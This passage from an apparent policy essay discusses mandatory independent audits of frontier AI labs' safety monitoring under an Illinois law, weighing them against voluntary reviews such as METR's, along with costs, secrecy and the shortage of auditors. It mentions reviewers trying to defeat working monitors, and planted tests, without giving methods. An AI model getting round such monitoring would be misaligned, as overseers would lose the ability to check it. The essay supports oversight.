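Labs already invite outsiders to test their monitoring, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with METR. These reviews went deeper in one respect than the Illinois audit may, because the reviewers tried to defeat working systems instead of only reading about them.

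The weakness of voluntary reviews is that they depend on the lab's consent. Brundage and colleagues found that reviewers usually get access to private information through individual contracts, whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. A lab can invite reviewers to examine only its strongest work, or invite none in a year when it has done badly. No rule required OpenAI to invite its reviewers back to check its fixes.

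When the law requires an annual review, a lab cannot choose whether or when to have one. Illinois also sets the minimum scope and requires publication. The best arrangement would require reviews by law and leave reviewers free to attack live systems, as METR did. Voluntary reviews would still be useful for new methods that no auditing standard yet covers.

### Cost, secrecy and a shortage of auditors

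A serious audit is unlikely to be a major financial burden for the companies these laws cover. A $5 million audit, for example, would be 1% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and 0.01% for one with $50 billion. The time engineers spend answering the auditor's questions may be worth more than the fee, especially if several governments demand separate audits. Governments could avoid this duplication by accepting each other's audits. Illinois already plans to accept compliance with a federal law in place of its own, but only if that law requires equivalent independent audits.

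A more serious concern is that an auditor who knows how a monitor works, or where a lab stores its weights, is a target for spies and thieves. Brundage and colleagues answer that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and security testers under strict conditions. They suggest letting only part of the audit team see the most dangerous material, on the company's premises. This protects the secrets, but readers of the public report then have to trust the auditor's judgement. Illinois should have required that regulators receive the full report, as Brundage and colleagues recommend in some cases, so that someone else could at least check that judgement.

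There may also be too few good auditors. The work needs people who understand frontier models, security and auditing, and many of them work for the labs or have financial ties to them. Strict independence rules shrink the pool further. The 2028 start gives Illinois some time, and auditors can form teams across organisations to cover the skills needed. But if only a few firms audit a few labs, each lab will be a very important client. Even a fee that doesn't depend on the findings can influence an auditor who hopes to be hired again next year. Brundage and colleagues want waiting periods for people who move between labs and auditors, and new payment arrangements that make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine.

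Audits can also become a formality in which a company produces the documents the auditor expects and the auditor confirms that they exist. This is a danger in Illinois, where auditors mainly check whether a company followed its own plan. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their own measures and compare a company with industry best practice as well as with its own promises. They also propose a body, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American public companies, to inspect auditors and withdraw accreditation from poor ones. Planted tests would help too, because a company can't pass them by writing a better document.

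Congress could still override Illinois's audit requirement before audits begin in 2028. The Senate draft reported in September would have overridden state AI laws. If Congress doesn't act, most large developers will find the requirement hard to avoid. State lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois together make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026).
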